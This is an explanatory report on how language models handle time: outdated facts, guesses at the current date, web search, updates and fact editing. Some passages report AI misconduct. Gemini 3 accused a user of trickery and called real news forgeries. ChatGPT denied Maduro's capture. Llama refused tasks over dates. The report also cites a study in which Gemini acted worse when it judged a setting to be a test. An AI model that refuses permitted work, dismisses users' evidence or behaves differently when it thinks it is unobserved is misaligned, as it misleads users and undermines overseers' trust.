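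On the 92% of questions where the role had changed hands at least once before the cutoff, the past rate of change alone reached an AUC of 0.709, better than any of the confidence methods, and the probe reached 0.905. On the remaining 8%, the rate is zero for every fact and can't rank them, but the probe still reached 0.777. The hidden states therefore contain more than the average rate, perhaps including how long the current holder had served. The probe did worst on facts that rarely appear with dates in a large public collection of web text, which would be expected if it relies on those dates.

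A second probe distinguished answers that were already out of date at the cutoff from invented ones, with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.99. Some of these results are based on very few cases. For example, Qwen 2.5 gave only 18 such outdated answers in the whole dataset.

Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between their two cutoffs. The probe score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff in at least 97.5% of comparisons, which they take as evidence that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the labels alone could push the scores apart. One comparison also used 985 questions, but a held-out fifth of the earlier model's post-cutoff questions would be only about 400, so many of the 985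 were probably about facts used to train the probe.

The practical gain from the probe is moderate. In a simulation, Elbadry and colleagues used each method to choose 20% of the questions to check against Wikidata. Choosing with the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the past rate of change and 45% for the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. Choosing at random would catch 20%, so uncertainty is more useful here than its near-chance AUC suggests. Final answers were correct 76.5% of the time with the probe and 73.0% with uncertainty.

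The probe also has to be trained on facts known to have changed since the cutoff, and only someone with access to the model's internals can use it. It worked less well on types of fact that were missing from its training data. In a larger dataset with 18 types, its average AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 when tested on a missing type. Elbadry and colleagues leave larger models and software for later work.

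### Outdated code

The right answer to a programming question can change when a library, a collection of ready-made code, is updated. Pandas, a widely used Python library for handling tables, had a function called append for adding rows until its developers removed it in version 2.0, in April 2023. Programmers now use concat instead. Years of tutorials written before the change use append, so a model can still write it even if its training text includes the announcement of the removal.

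append still works in older versions of pandas, so whether it is wrong depends on the project. The version is a hidden context, as the month was for the wholesaler's winter orders, and stating the version removes the drift. But much of the code on the web doesn't mention a version, which makes it harder for a model to learn which functions belong to which version.

This mistake is at least easy to detect, because a program that calls a missing function stops with an error. A programmer who runs it learns within seconds that the code is wrong. An AI agent that runs its own code gets the same feedback and can correct the mistake.

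An outdated recommendation to install a version with a known security flaw produces no error to alert the user. In December 2021, the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. A model whose training data ended that autumn could easily have recommended version 2.14.1, which has the flaw, and the program would have worked normally until someone attacked it.

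The past rate of change can also be used to estimate the risk to a whole project, which typically depends on many libraries. Suppose a project uses 50, and a serious flaw is discovered in each once every 20 years on average. Six months after the cutoff, the chance that at least one of the recommended versions has a newly discovered flaw is 1 − exp(−50 × 0.05 × 0.5), or 71%. For any single library it is only 2.5%, so a model that judged each recommendation separately would rarely have reason to warn anyone. Checking the whole list against a current database of known flaws every time is safer.

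## Do language models know what the date is?

A language model has no clock, so it has to get today's date from its prompt, from a tool such as a web search, or by guessing. It needs the date to estimate how likely a fact is to have changed since its knowledge cutoff. A wrong guess can make even a simple answer wrong. If the ice-cream wholesaler asked a chatbot in early 2026 when Easter would fall "this year", a model that assumed the year was 2025 would answer 20 April instead of 5 April, and she would load her extra crates two weeks late.

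Many developers supply the date automatically. A chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text a model processes, can insert it before the user's first message. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines six open models whose templates do this. Five of the templates take the date from the computer's clock. The template for Llama 3.1 inserts 26 July 2024 unless the operator's software supplies another date, so the date in a prompt can be outdated.

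Models can't measure elapsed time directly either. Models in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) relied on clues such as the length of the text, its content and any timestamps to judge how long a dialogue had lasted.

### Why the best guess is well after the cutoff

A model that takes its cutoff as today's date will be wrong for as long as the public uses it, because its developer has to finish training and testing it before release. If people use the model at a steady rate until the developer withdraws it, the guess with the smallest average error is the middle of that period:

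best guess = cutoff + time from cutoff to release + half the time in service

Pęzik and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4 with a stated cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of 22 May 2025, a gap of nearly four months. If the model stays in service for a year, its best guess of the current date is about 20 November 2025, almost ten months after the cutoff. The best guess of the year depends on how long the model is in service. Over one year, 61% of the days fall in 2025. Over two years, only 31% do, and 2026 becomes the better guess at 50%.

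The model also needs to estimate its own cutoff correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated April 2024, and adding the same gap and the same half year to that date gives mid-February 2025, three months before its release. Training data contains relatively little text about the last months before a cutoff, so a model should probably move its estimate of the cutoff later before adding anything to it.

### Two tests of the current year

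van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured what year models assume when nobody tells them. Their associative test never mentions the present. It gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compares the probabilities of the possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The associative year is the first year after which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past ones. If "was" and "were" have a combined probability of 70% after "In 2022 there" but 40% after "In 2023 there", and the other three words make up the rest, the associative year is 2023.

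The researchers ran this test on 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The associative year missed the training cutoff by an average of about ten months. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was too early in eight and too late in one. The older perplexity method from *Dated Data* missed by an average of 2.7 years on the same models.

Those ten months are measured from the cutoff, so they understate how far the models are from the real date. Three Llama models with a cutoff of December 2023 had an associative year of 2022, and Zahran and colleagues were still running instruction-trained versions of two of them in 2026.

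The pattern of tenses comes from the training text. The associative year of the smaller OLMo2 model rose from 2021 after the first of two training stages to 2023 after the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the text, and these counts implied a similar rise.

The declarative test consists of ten questions about the current year, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models answer erratically. The smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the model answered 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in those conversations by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly the same amount. A developer who fine-tunes a model on last year's conversations can therefore expect it to give last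 year as the current year.

Remembered events are a poorer guide to the date than verb tense. The researchers asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent Winter Olympics. Base models named the one that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older one 81% of the time. A model that estimated the date from the latest events it could recall would usually guess much too early.

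### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

After fine-tuning, both tests usually give a year close to the cutoff, but they appear to depend on different processes inside the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that controls the tense. When they ran the model on one year but replaced the value along that direction with the value from another year, the predicted tense changed to match the second year. This resembles how models recall facts, with the tense retrieved from the year much as a capital is retrieved from the name of its country.

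For the declarative test, they switched off small parts of the network one after another and recorded how the answer changed. Which parts mattered depended on the wording of the question. The first word often had the most influence, even when it had nothing to do with time. They found no pathway common to all the wordings, though this kind of search in one model can't prove that none exists.

The difference between the declared year and the associative year matters when an operator tries to update the date. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that stated the current year. They tested it with system prompts naming each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declared year matched the prompt in 94.6% of trials, while the associative year matched in six trials (1.7%). The associative year always stayed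 between 2019 and 2030, so the prompt may have had little effect even in those six.

This is a harsher test than ordinary use, where the real date is usually at most a few years after the cutoff. The associative year moved to 2029 when the prompt gave that year, but reached only 2024 when the prompt gave 2041.

Larger and newer models produced mixed results:

| Model | Declared year matched the prompt | Associative year matched the prompt |
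|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Other remedies also failed to move both years together. Fine-tuning on shifted dates moved the declared year, but the associative year matched the target in only one of eight models. Editing a model's parameters directly could change either year but barely changed the other.

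### What this means for large commercial models

A date in the prompt is probably enough for the Easter question, because the model only has to read the year and use it. It may be less reliable when the model has to decide whether something has already happened. A user's report on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, looks like an example. Gemini was reviewing a document that cited sources from January and March 2025. In its comments, it gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but recommended rewriting events from those months as future possibilities. This mismatch between date and tense resembles the one in the experiments, though a single report can't show that the cause was the same.

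The study does not establish that the largest commercial models have this split. Its largest model had 27 billion parameters, and the match between the associative year and the prompt rose and fell irregularly with size. The associative test also measures only the next word of a fragment. A model that writes out its reasoning can compare two dates before it chooses a tense, so it may do better in practice than the test suggests.

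### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A well-known failure of this kind happened on 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had early access to the model and told it the date. According to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana, the model answered that the year was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed details that supposedly proved this.

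Karpathy then found that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model found the same news itself, accepted the date and apologized. The articles he had supplied and the search results both reached the model as data in its prompt, but a user can forge an article more easily than the output of a search tool. Some suspicion of what users supply is useful because people try to trick models.

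The larger mistake was the starting guess about the year. Suppose a model judges that it is 20 times as likely to see such articles in 2025 as to see forged ones in 2024. If it starts with a 1% chance that the year is 2025, the articles raise that to only 17%, and forgery is still the more likely explanation, but if it starts with 90%, they raise it to over 99%. Gemini 3 Pro had a stated cutoff of January 2025, so the public could not have been using it in 2024. Even 2025 was the correct year for only about six weeks after the model's release.

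Similar reports came before and after this episode. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison, in which Google's Nano Banana model placed December 2024 in the future despite a documented cutoff of June 2025. In February 2026, users still saw the problem in Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning. The model had access to search and the correct date, but its reasoning described 2026 news as satire, a hypothetical scenario or a test. It usually gave a reasonable answer after spending much of its reasoning on whether the present was real.

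A model that mistakes a real task for a simulation could do worse than waste time. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions in tests even when it reasoned that the setting was contrived. Reasoning this way sometimes made such actions more frequent, typically when the model treated the setting as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The test settings really were artificial, so it is only a conjecture that a model might behave the same way if it decided a real task was simulated because the date seemed too late.

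### How common is the problem?

The Gemini reports show that the failure can happen, but not how often, because people publish strange conversations and ignore the ones in which the model accepts the date. If one conversation in 10,000 went wrong, a million conversations would still produce 100 failures to report.

Zahran and colleagues provide a better, though indirect, measurement. They gave six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters the same tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, changing only the date in the prompt. The Llama models disputed some dates far from the present. With the date set to 1 July 1963, for example, Llama 3.2 3B responded that the computer had not yet been invented. Its score for following instructions fell by about 20 points, and most of the answers that changed from right to wrong at such dates were refusals.

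No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models, even though the Llama template lists a cutoff of December 2023. Models can therefore work normally with a date more than two years after their cutoff. But the test questions were unrelated to current events, so they did not test whether the models would reject recent news.

Neither Zahran and colleagues nor van Adrichem and colleagues tested the flagship commercial models of late 2026, so we shouldn't assume that these still behave like Gemini 3. An operator with access to one could test this fairly cheaply by asking it a few hundred questions about recent news, once with the date in the prompt and once without, and counting how often it disputes the date.

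### Did GPT-4 take a winter break?

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, giving shorter answers or refusing tasks. One proposed explanation was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people work less in December and was imitating them because its prompt contained the date.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested whether the date given to GPT-4 Turbo affects the length of its answers. According to Simon Willison's blog, Lynch gave the model one programming task with two system prompts, one setting the date in May and the other in December, and collected 477 answers for each. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. A t-test put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at less than one in four million.

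Others could not reproduce the result. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, the computer scientist Ian Arawjo found no difference when he repeated the experiment, and he objected to the t-test because the lengths did not follow a bell curve. Another attempt, described in Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, had a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

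The objection that the data don't follow a bell curve is weak, because a t-test with 477 answers per group still works on fairly uneven data. The failed replications matter more, but a small replication can easily miss a real difference. Lynch's figures imply that a replication would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and each GPT-4 answer cost money.

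A better reason for doubt is that Lynch compared only two prompts on one task. Zahran and colleagues have since found that almost any change of date alters a model's answers. Switching between two ordinary dates changed the length of answers to the same question by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. A 5% difference on one task could therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than winter. Testing the winter explanation would require many tasks and several dates in each month.

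The timing of the complaints doesn't fit well either, since the Ximalaya team dates them from OpenAI's developer event on 6 November. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven and quoted OpenAI as saying the change was unintentional and the company was looking into a fix. The claim is best treated as an interesting result from a single test of an old model.

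### What the date changes in newer tests

Zahran and colleagues scored each model under nine dates from 2024 to 2026, with everything else fixed. Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of test answers switched between right and wrong, but the overall score moved by only about 2 points because the switches went in both directions. For example, in 100 questions, four or five answers might go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Most of the switching comes from a general sensitivity to small changes, not from knowledge of the calendar.

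*Dating the Model* (2026) reported a larger effect. Using dates in 2024, it found that accuracy varied substantially and the ranking of models changed, even for the largest models. It measured the gap between each model's best and worst dates, which grows as more dates are tried, even if the variation is random. When Zahran and colleagues also looked for the two most different dates, they found a median gap of 6.2 points.

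In the experiment, the month affected the output of the Llama models. January dates changed the output of Llama 3.2 3B five times as much as a typical date did, and December dates about twice as much. In Mistral's model and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the year mattered more. The experiment measured how much the output differed from the output for a July date, which doesn't show that the model put in less effort in winter. It also could not isolate the cause.

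The effect can still make a safety monitor less reliable. In one test, a monitor that flags harmful prompts from Llama 3.2 3B's internal activations normally missed 2.4% of them, but it missed between 3.7% and 4.4% with some dates in mid-December and mid-January. An operator who calibrated such a monitor in summer should check it again with winter dates.

A model's answer should sometimes depend on the season. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a model to simulate travel choices and told it whether the trip was in summer or winter. On a scale where 0 means identical choices and 1 means no overlap, the choices for the two seasons differed by 0.311, compared with 0.574 for a change in the traveller's age. If the wholesaler asks in December how many crates to stock next week, the model needs to account for the month, so she should put the current date in the prompt.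 She should use one fixed date, however, when she compares two models on the same test.

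## Do web search and model updates prevent outdated answers?

Web search and model updates both make outdated answers less common, but neither prevents them. With web search, a program finds web pages and adds their text to the prompt, so the model can use news from after its knowledge cutoff. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, doesn't change the model's parameters as an update does. A search can pick up a story within minutes, but an updated model usually reaches the public months after its training text ends.

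Suppose someone asks a chatbot who supplies the town's kiosks, after the competitor has taken over from the ice-cream wholesaler. Several steps have to go right:

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Notice that the answer may have changed | The question contains no date and no word such as "now", so the model treats it like a question about geography |
| Decide to search | The software judges that a search isn't worth the time |
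| Find a current page | The top result is the wholesaler's old website, which still describes her as the only supplier |
| Prefer the page to memory | The model finds a news story about the competitor but dismisses it as a mistake |
| State the date | The answer names the wholesaler without mentioning that the page is two years old |

Stating the date doesn't make an answer more accurate, but it lets the user judge whether to check it.

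A failure at one of the other steps matters only if the fact has changed. Suppose 20% of the facts that people ask about have changed since the cutoff, and each of the first four steps works 95% of the time. At least one of the four then fails 19% of the time, so search cuts the share of outdated answers from 20% to about 4% (0.2 × 19%). With breaking news, every question is about something that has changed, so the same system would give an outdated answer 19% of the time.

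### The Maduro test

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. An Associated Press story on the attack by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) is timestamped 8:35 am US Eastern time. Shortly before 9 am, Wired asked four chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Perplexity, a search service that writes answers.

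Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes chatbot replies reported by Wired. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", insisted that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or social media had confused the user. Perplexity also denied the event. Claude first answered that it had no information about a capture, then searched the web. Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google had not gotten the news wrong.

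Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because the models' training data ended before Maduro was captured. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. That explains why the model lacked the news, but not why it answered wrongly. Its training data could show only that nobody had captured Maduro by September 2024, and didn't cover the next 15 months. A model that doesn't search could still answer that it has no information after its cutoff, as Claude did at first.

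Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center rejected Wired's explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers attributed the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Live search costs money and slows the answer, so the software decides for each question whether to search, and the companies don't disclose how it decides.

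The second test is good evidence that ChatGPT could have found the news, but weaker evidence that its decisions were inconsistent. By 5 January, two more days of coverage had appeared, and OpenAI might have adjusted the software. Some commenters on Slashdot's post reported correct answers from ChatGPT as early as that Saturday afternoon. To measure inconsistency, the researchers would have needed to ask the same question many times within an hour.

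Software that searches only when a fact seems likely to have changed would have had little reason to search here if it considered only the past, because Maduro had been president since 2013. But the question itself was evidence that he had been captured. Suppose the chance of his capture in the 15 months after the cutoff was 1%, and people are 200 times as likely to ask about a capture if there has been one. The question then raises the chance to 67%, which easily justifies a few seconds of searching.

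Perplexity's failure may have had a different cause. A company spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this means the system spent fewer computing resources on it, so the answer could have come from old data. The answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so Perplexity had fairly recent information and may have relied on a page that was a few weeks old. Perplexity did give a date, but it then suggested that reports of his capture probably came from misinformation, a claim that information from late 2025 could not support.

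CJR calls such failures a product defect, because the companies advertise live search as the way to keep answers current. This is fair, especially for Perplexity, which promises real-time answers. Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be out of date is still useful, but users can't see which questions the software answered without searching.

Wired's test covered one event, and the replies it published are single answers. The test shows that the failure can happen even when a correct story is already online, but not how often it happens or which chatbot is best.

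### Election questions

Anthropic tested how often its models choose to search the web when asked about the US midterm elections, using more than 200 questions, each in three versions (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic concluded that users asking about the midterms consistently reach up-to-date information.

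Web search doesn't reliably prevent outdated answers. Opus 4.7 didn't run a search on about one question in 12, and a search doesn't guarantee that the model finds a current page or uses it correctly. The published examples also mention "2026" or the "current" candidates, which makes it easy to notice that the answer depends on the date. Someone who asks only what identification to bring to the polling station gives the model less of a hint.

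Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported on a much larger test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Their test covered 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search services. The nonprofit's contractor, Dewey Digital, took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

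The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven services answered equally many questions, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two services built into Google Search) must have averaged about 7%. Three of these four are primarily search products, so searching nearly every time probably helps, though it doesn't remove the errors. Refusals complicate the comparison, because a chatbot that declines difficult questions makes fewer mistakes. Across the services, 14% of a set of English voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 32% of the same questions in Spanish.

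NPR reported these results in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's report, Anthropic objected that part of the research used its API, the interface through which other software sends questions to Claude. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar.

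The reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because similar answers can come with different warnings. Anthropic's website shows a banner that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information. A voter using the website might get the same wrong deadline as someone elsewhere but have a better chance of noticing the mistake.

The search setting also matters, because Claude can look up news only when web search is on. The seven services gave about ten citations per answer on average, so most answers must have involved a search, but we can't tell from the average whether Claude's did. Claude got 33% of answers wrong. If it searched for at least 92% of the questions, as in Anthropic's own test, skipped searches could explain at most 8 of those 33 percentage points. At least 25 would then come from finding or using the wrong information.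 These bounds are rough because the two tests used different questions and probably different models.

States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports a more favourable result from two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026. In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. In the second, neither service made a verifiable factual error, though many answers were incomplete or didn't direct voters to the official state website.

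The October results don't necessarily mean that ChatGPT got worse after that. The nonprofit asked about particular races shortly before an election, when deadlines matter and details change, and it may have judged answers more strictly. Also, even if a test finds no errors in 300 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%.

### Outdated or simply wrong?

The 13.9% figure combines answers that used to be right with answers that were never right, so it isn't a rate of outdated answers. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were "incomplete or outdated". That category is even broader, so this figure isn't a rate of outdated answers either.

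A researcher could separate them by checking whether each wrong answer was correct at an earlier date. In one of the nonprofit's examples, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. The general election was on 5 November in 2024 and 3 November in 2026, so a deadline set a fixed number of days before the election fell two days earlier in 2026. A chatbot that repeated the 2024 dates would give deadlines two days too late. The Michigan error fits this pattern but could have another cause.

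For the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a Senate race, although the state had none in 2026. Missouri elected senators in 2022 and 2024, so ChatGPT could have taken the race from an old page. The answer was outdated if the guide named the 2024 candidates, and invented if it named people who had never run.

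Many of the errors the Post found had a different cause. Chatbots often cited websites that contained false information and appeared to be partly written by AI. These chatbots did search, but they relied on inaccurate pages over what they had learned in training. Searching more often would not correct such errors and could make them more common.

One remedy is to have the program use a regularly updated database instead of choosing among web pages. In October, Anthropic announced that Claude would use verified voting information from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). OpenAI has a similar partnership, but Schaul and Duncan found that these arrangements did not prevent significant errors. A voter guide also needs the right district and a list of candidates,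 and the chatbots failed to name an address's congressional district 48% of the time.

Even a low error rate can affect many people, because election questions are fairly common. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about one in 200 US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting during the week analysed.

### When memory and the retrieved page disagree

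Even when a model finds a current page, it may reject the information as false. When Andrej Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles, it dismissed them as forgeries. Fact-checking tests provide more systematic evidence of this problem.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked models to label about 6,000 claims "true", "false" or "unknown". GPT-4o answered "unknown" for 4% of well-known facts but for 32% of reported events, so it partly detected when its memory wasn't enough. But its verdicts on events were no better than guessing, with a correlation of about zero with the truth. Yang and colleagues found that live search significantly improved fact-checking.

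All seven language models in the main comparison scored higher on the whole test than on any of its three types of claim. This can happen if a model tends to accept claims that resemble textbook facts and reject claims that resemble rumours. That habit works well on a mixture of textbook facts and rumours, but it doesn't help much in telling true events from false ones. It would also lead a model to reject the news of Maduro's capture, which was true but sounded like a rumour.

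Models can also replace a correct answer with a false one from a retrieved page. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested this in *ClashEval* (2024) by putting false information into the retrieved text. Models that had answered correctly from memory switched to the false answer more than 60% of the time. They switched less often when the false information was more extreme or when they had been more confident in their first answer.

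Models tend to keep their own answer when they are confident in it or when a web page gives a very different one. This helps against misprints, such as a page that gives the distance from a town to the coast as 4,000 kilometres instead of 40. But breaking news is also often very different from what a model has learned, and the model may be very confident about a president who has been in office for years. A better rule would consider how quickly each kind of fact changes, because a recent page that contradicts the model is probably wrong about a distance but probably right about who holds an office.

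Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after it had published articles correcting them. The claims concerned subjects such as AI-generated images and wars. Several models repeated misinformation both times. Before publication, there may have been no good page to find. Afterwards there was at least one, so a model that still repeated the claim had not searched, had not found the correction, or had found it but not relied on it. These claims were false from the start rather than outdated, but the same failures would let an outdated answer through as well.

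Retrieved text also gets old during a conversation. If the wholesaler asks an AI agent for tomorrow's weather at 8 am and again at 4 pm, the agent should look up the forecast again, but it can reuse its earlier answer about the distance to the coast. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared such decisions with people's preferences about when an agent should repeat a lookup. Most models did only slightly better than chance without timestamps, and the best agreement with timestamps was only around 65%. Agents skipped lookups they needed and repeated ones they didn't. A simple remedy is to give each retrieved item an expiry time, perhaps three hours for a forecast and a year for a distance, so that the software can determine when a new lookup is due.

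### Continued pretraining

The alternative to looking facts up is to change what the model has learned. In continued pretraining, the developer takes an existing model and resumes its original training on newer text. The model again learns to predict each next word, and training reduces the loss

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next word)

averaged over the text. Suppose a new article states that the competitor supplies the kiosks, and the model gives the competitor's name a probability of 10%. The loss on that word is 2.3. As training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.5, and the model becomes more likely to give the new name in its own answers.

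Developers limit forgetting by mixing some old text into the new training data. *TiC-LM* (2025), a study from Apple and its collaborators, tested this on 114 successive snapshots of the web. With a suitable training schedule and a fixed share of older text, models updated through continued pretraining predicted held-out text about as well as models trained from scratch, using 2.6 times less computation. Replaying old text was essential for general web pages but less important for pages on some specialized subjects.

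Cheaper training allows more frequent updates, but each new version still has a cutoff. Even with monthly updates, ChatGPT's training data would not have included Maduro's capture on the morning it happened. The earlier training text replayed during an update also contains the old answers, so outdated pages can still outnumber new ones.

### Fine-tuning on recent facts

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than continued pretraining, such as a few hundred articles or questions about the past month. It takes less time, but it is a poor way to teach facts. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared it with retrieval on questions that included some about recent events, and retrieval consistently gave better answers. The models had trouble learning a new fact from a single text and did better when they trained on many different wordings of it.

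This makes sense, because people can ask about a fact in many ways. A model trained only on "The competitor supplies the kiosks" has learned to continue that sentence, which may not help it answer "Where do the kiosks get their ice cream?" The experiment used small models that are now old, so larger ones may need fewer wordings. But mistakes are still easier to fix with retrieval, since an operator can correct a database page in seconds, while a fine-tuned model needs more training.

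### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing changes one fact directly and tries to leave everything else alone. A well-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one layer of the network as a table that a matrix W stores. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by W gives another list, the value, which carries information about that subject. To make the subject's key k* produce a new value v*, ROME changes the matrix to

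new W = W + (v* − W k*) uᵀ

where the program chooses u so that uᵀk* = 1. Multiplying the new matrix by k* then gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to uᵀk. The program chooses u to keep this number small for typical keys, so most other facts stay nearly the same.

The same property explains why an edit may not carry over to what follows from it. Suppose an operator edits the model so that it names the competitor as the kiosks' supplier. Several related answers should then change:

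- Asked which town the competitor supplies, the model starts from the competitor's key, which the edit barely affected.
- Asked what number a kiosk should call to order ice cream, it may have learned the wholesaler's number as a separate fact, and so never use the supplier's name at all.
- Asked where the supplier's warehouse is, it has to find the new supplier and then look up that firm's address, and the edited layer may come too late in the calculation to help with the second part.

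A person who learned a new fact would work out its consequences, but editing a fact in a model changes only one stored association. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested such consequences and found that editing methods often failed to change related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of these methods, probably because the model can then use the fact at every stage of its calculation. Search-assisted answering has the same advantage.

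An edit can also damage correct answers about the past. The wholesaler supplied the kiosks two years ago, and someone settling an old invoice may need to know that. If the operator replaces her name with the competitor's, the model may name the competitor as the supplier for every year. Editing is therefore better suited to correcting something that was never true than to recording a change. When a supplier, president or voting deadline changes, a dated database entry can keep the old answer, the new one and the date of the change.

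## Do people handle seasonal and temporal change better than automated adaptation?

People have an advantage over a program when they know about a change that hasn't reached the data, but simple formulas usually beat them at inferring a change from past figures. Most of the adjustments that forecasters make to computer forecasts don't seem to be based on outside knowledge, so the average benefit of letting people adjust the forecasts is small and uncertain.

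People can learn of a change before it appears in the data. Suppose an ice-cream wholesaler hears on Monday that her drivers will strike on Thursday. Her model can't predict the strike from temperatures and past orders, and no drift detector will raise an alarm until the vans stop. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula may predict well how often someone goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction for this week. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, adds the condition that the model must lack the information. If the model already has promotions as an input, a planner who adds crates for a promotion counts its effect twice.

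Automated methods apply the same rule to every product every day, which people can't do. In one of the field experiments below, 24 merchants handled 17,476 products between them. At five minutes per product, reviewing each product once would take about 60 hours per merchant.

### How often do adjustments help?

A judgmental adjustment is a change that a person makes to a model's forecast or its inputs. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for only just over half of the products. The datasets differed greatly. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) gives a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy, which apparently means the share of products.

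The share of products that benefit doesn't show how much a company gains. If the wholesaler's adjustments save 30 crates on 45% of days and waste 5 on the others, she saves a net average of almost 11 crates a day, even though most of her adjustments do harm.

Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, particularly when they were large. Wishful thinking and the fear of running out of stock may both explain some of this. In a survey that Fahimnia and colleagues cite, 63.9% of forecasters considered it more costly to forecast too little than too much. Fahimnia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too much during promotions when the task set a high target for keeping products in stock. A shop with such a target needs extra stock, but if the forecaster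 and the ordering program both add it, the shop buys it twice.

Downward adjustments may look better than they are if a company records deliveries instead of orders, because cutting the forecast also cuts the deliveries.

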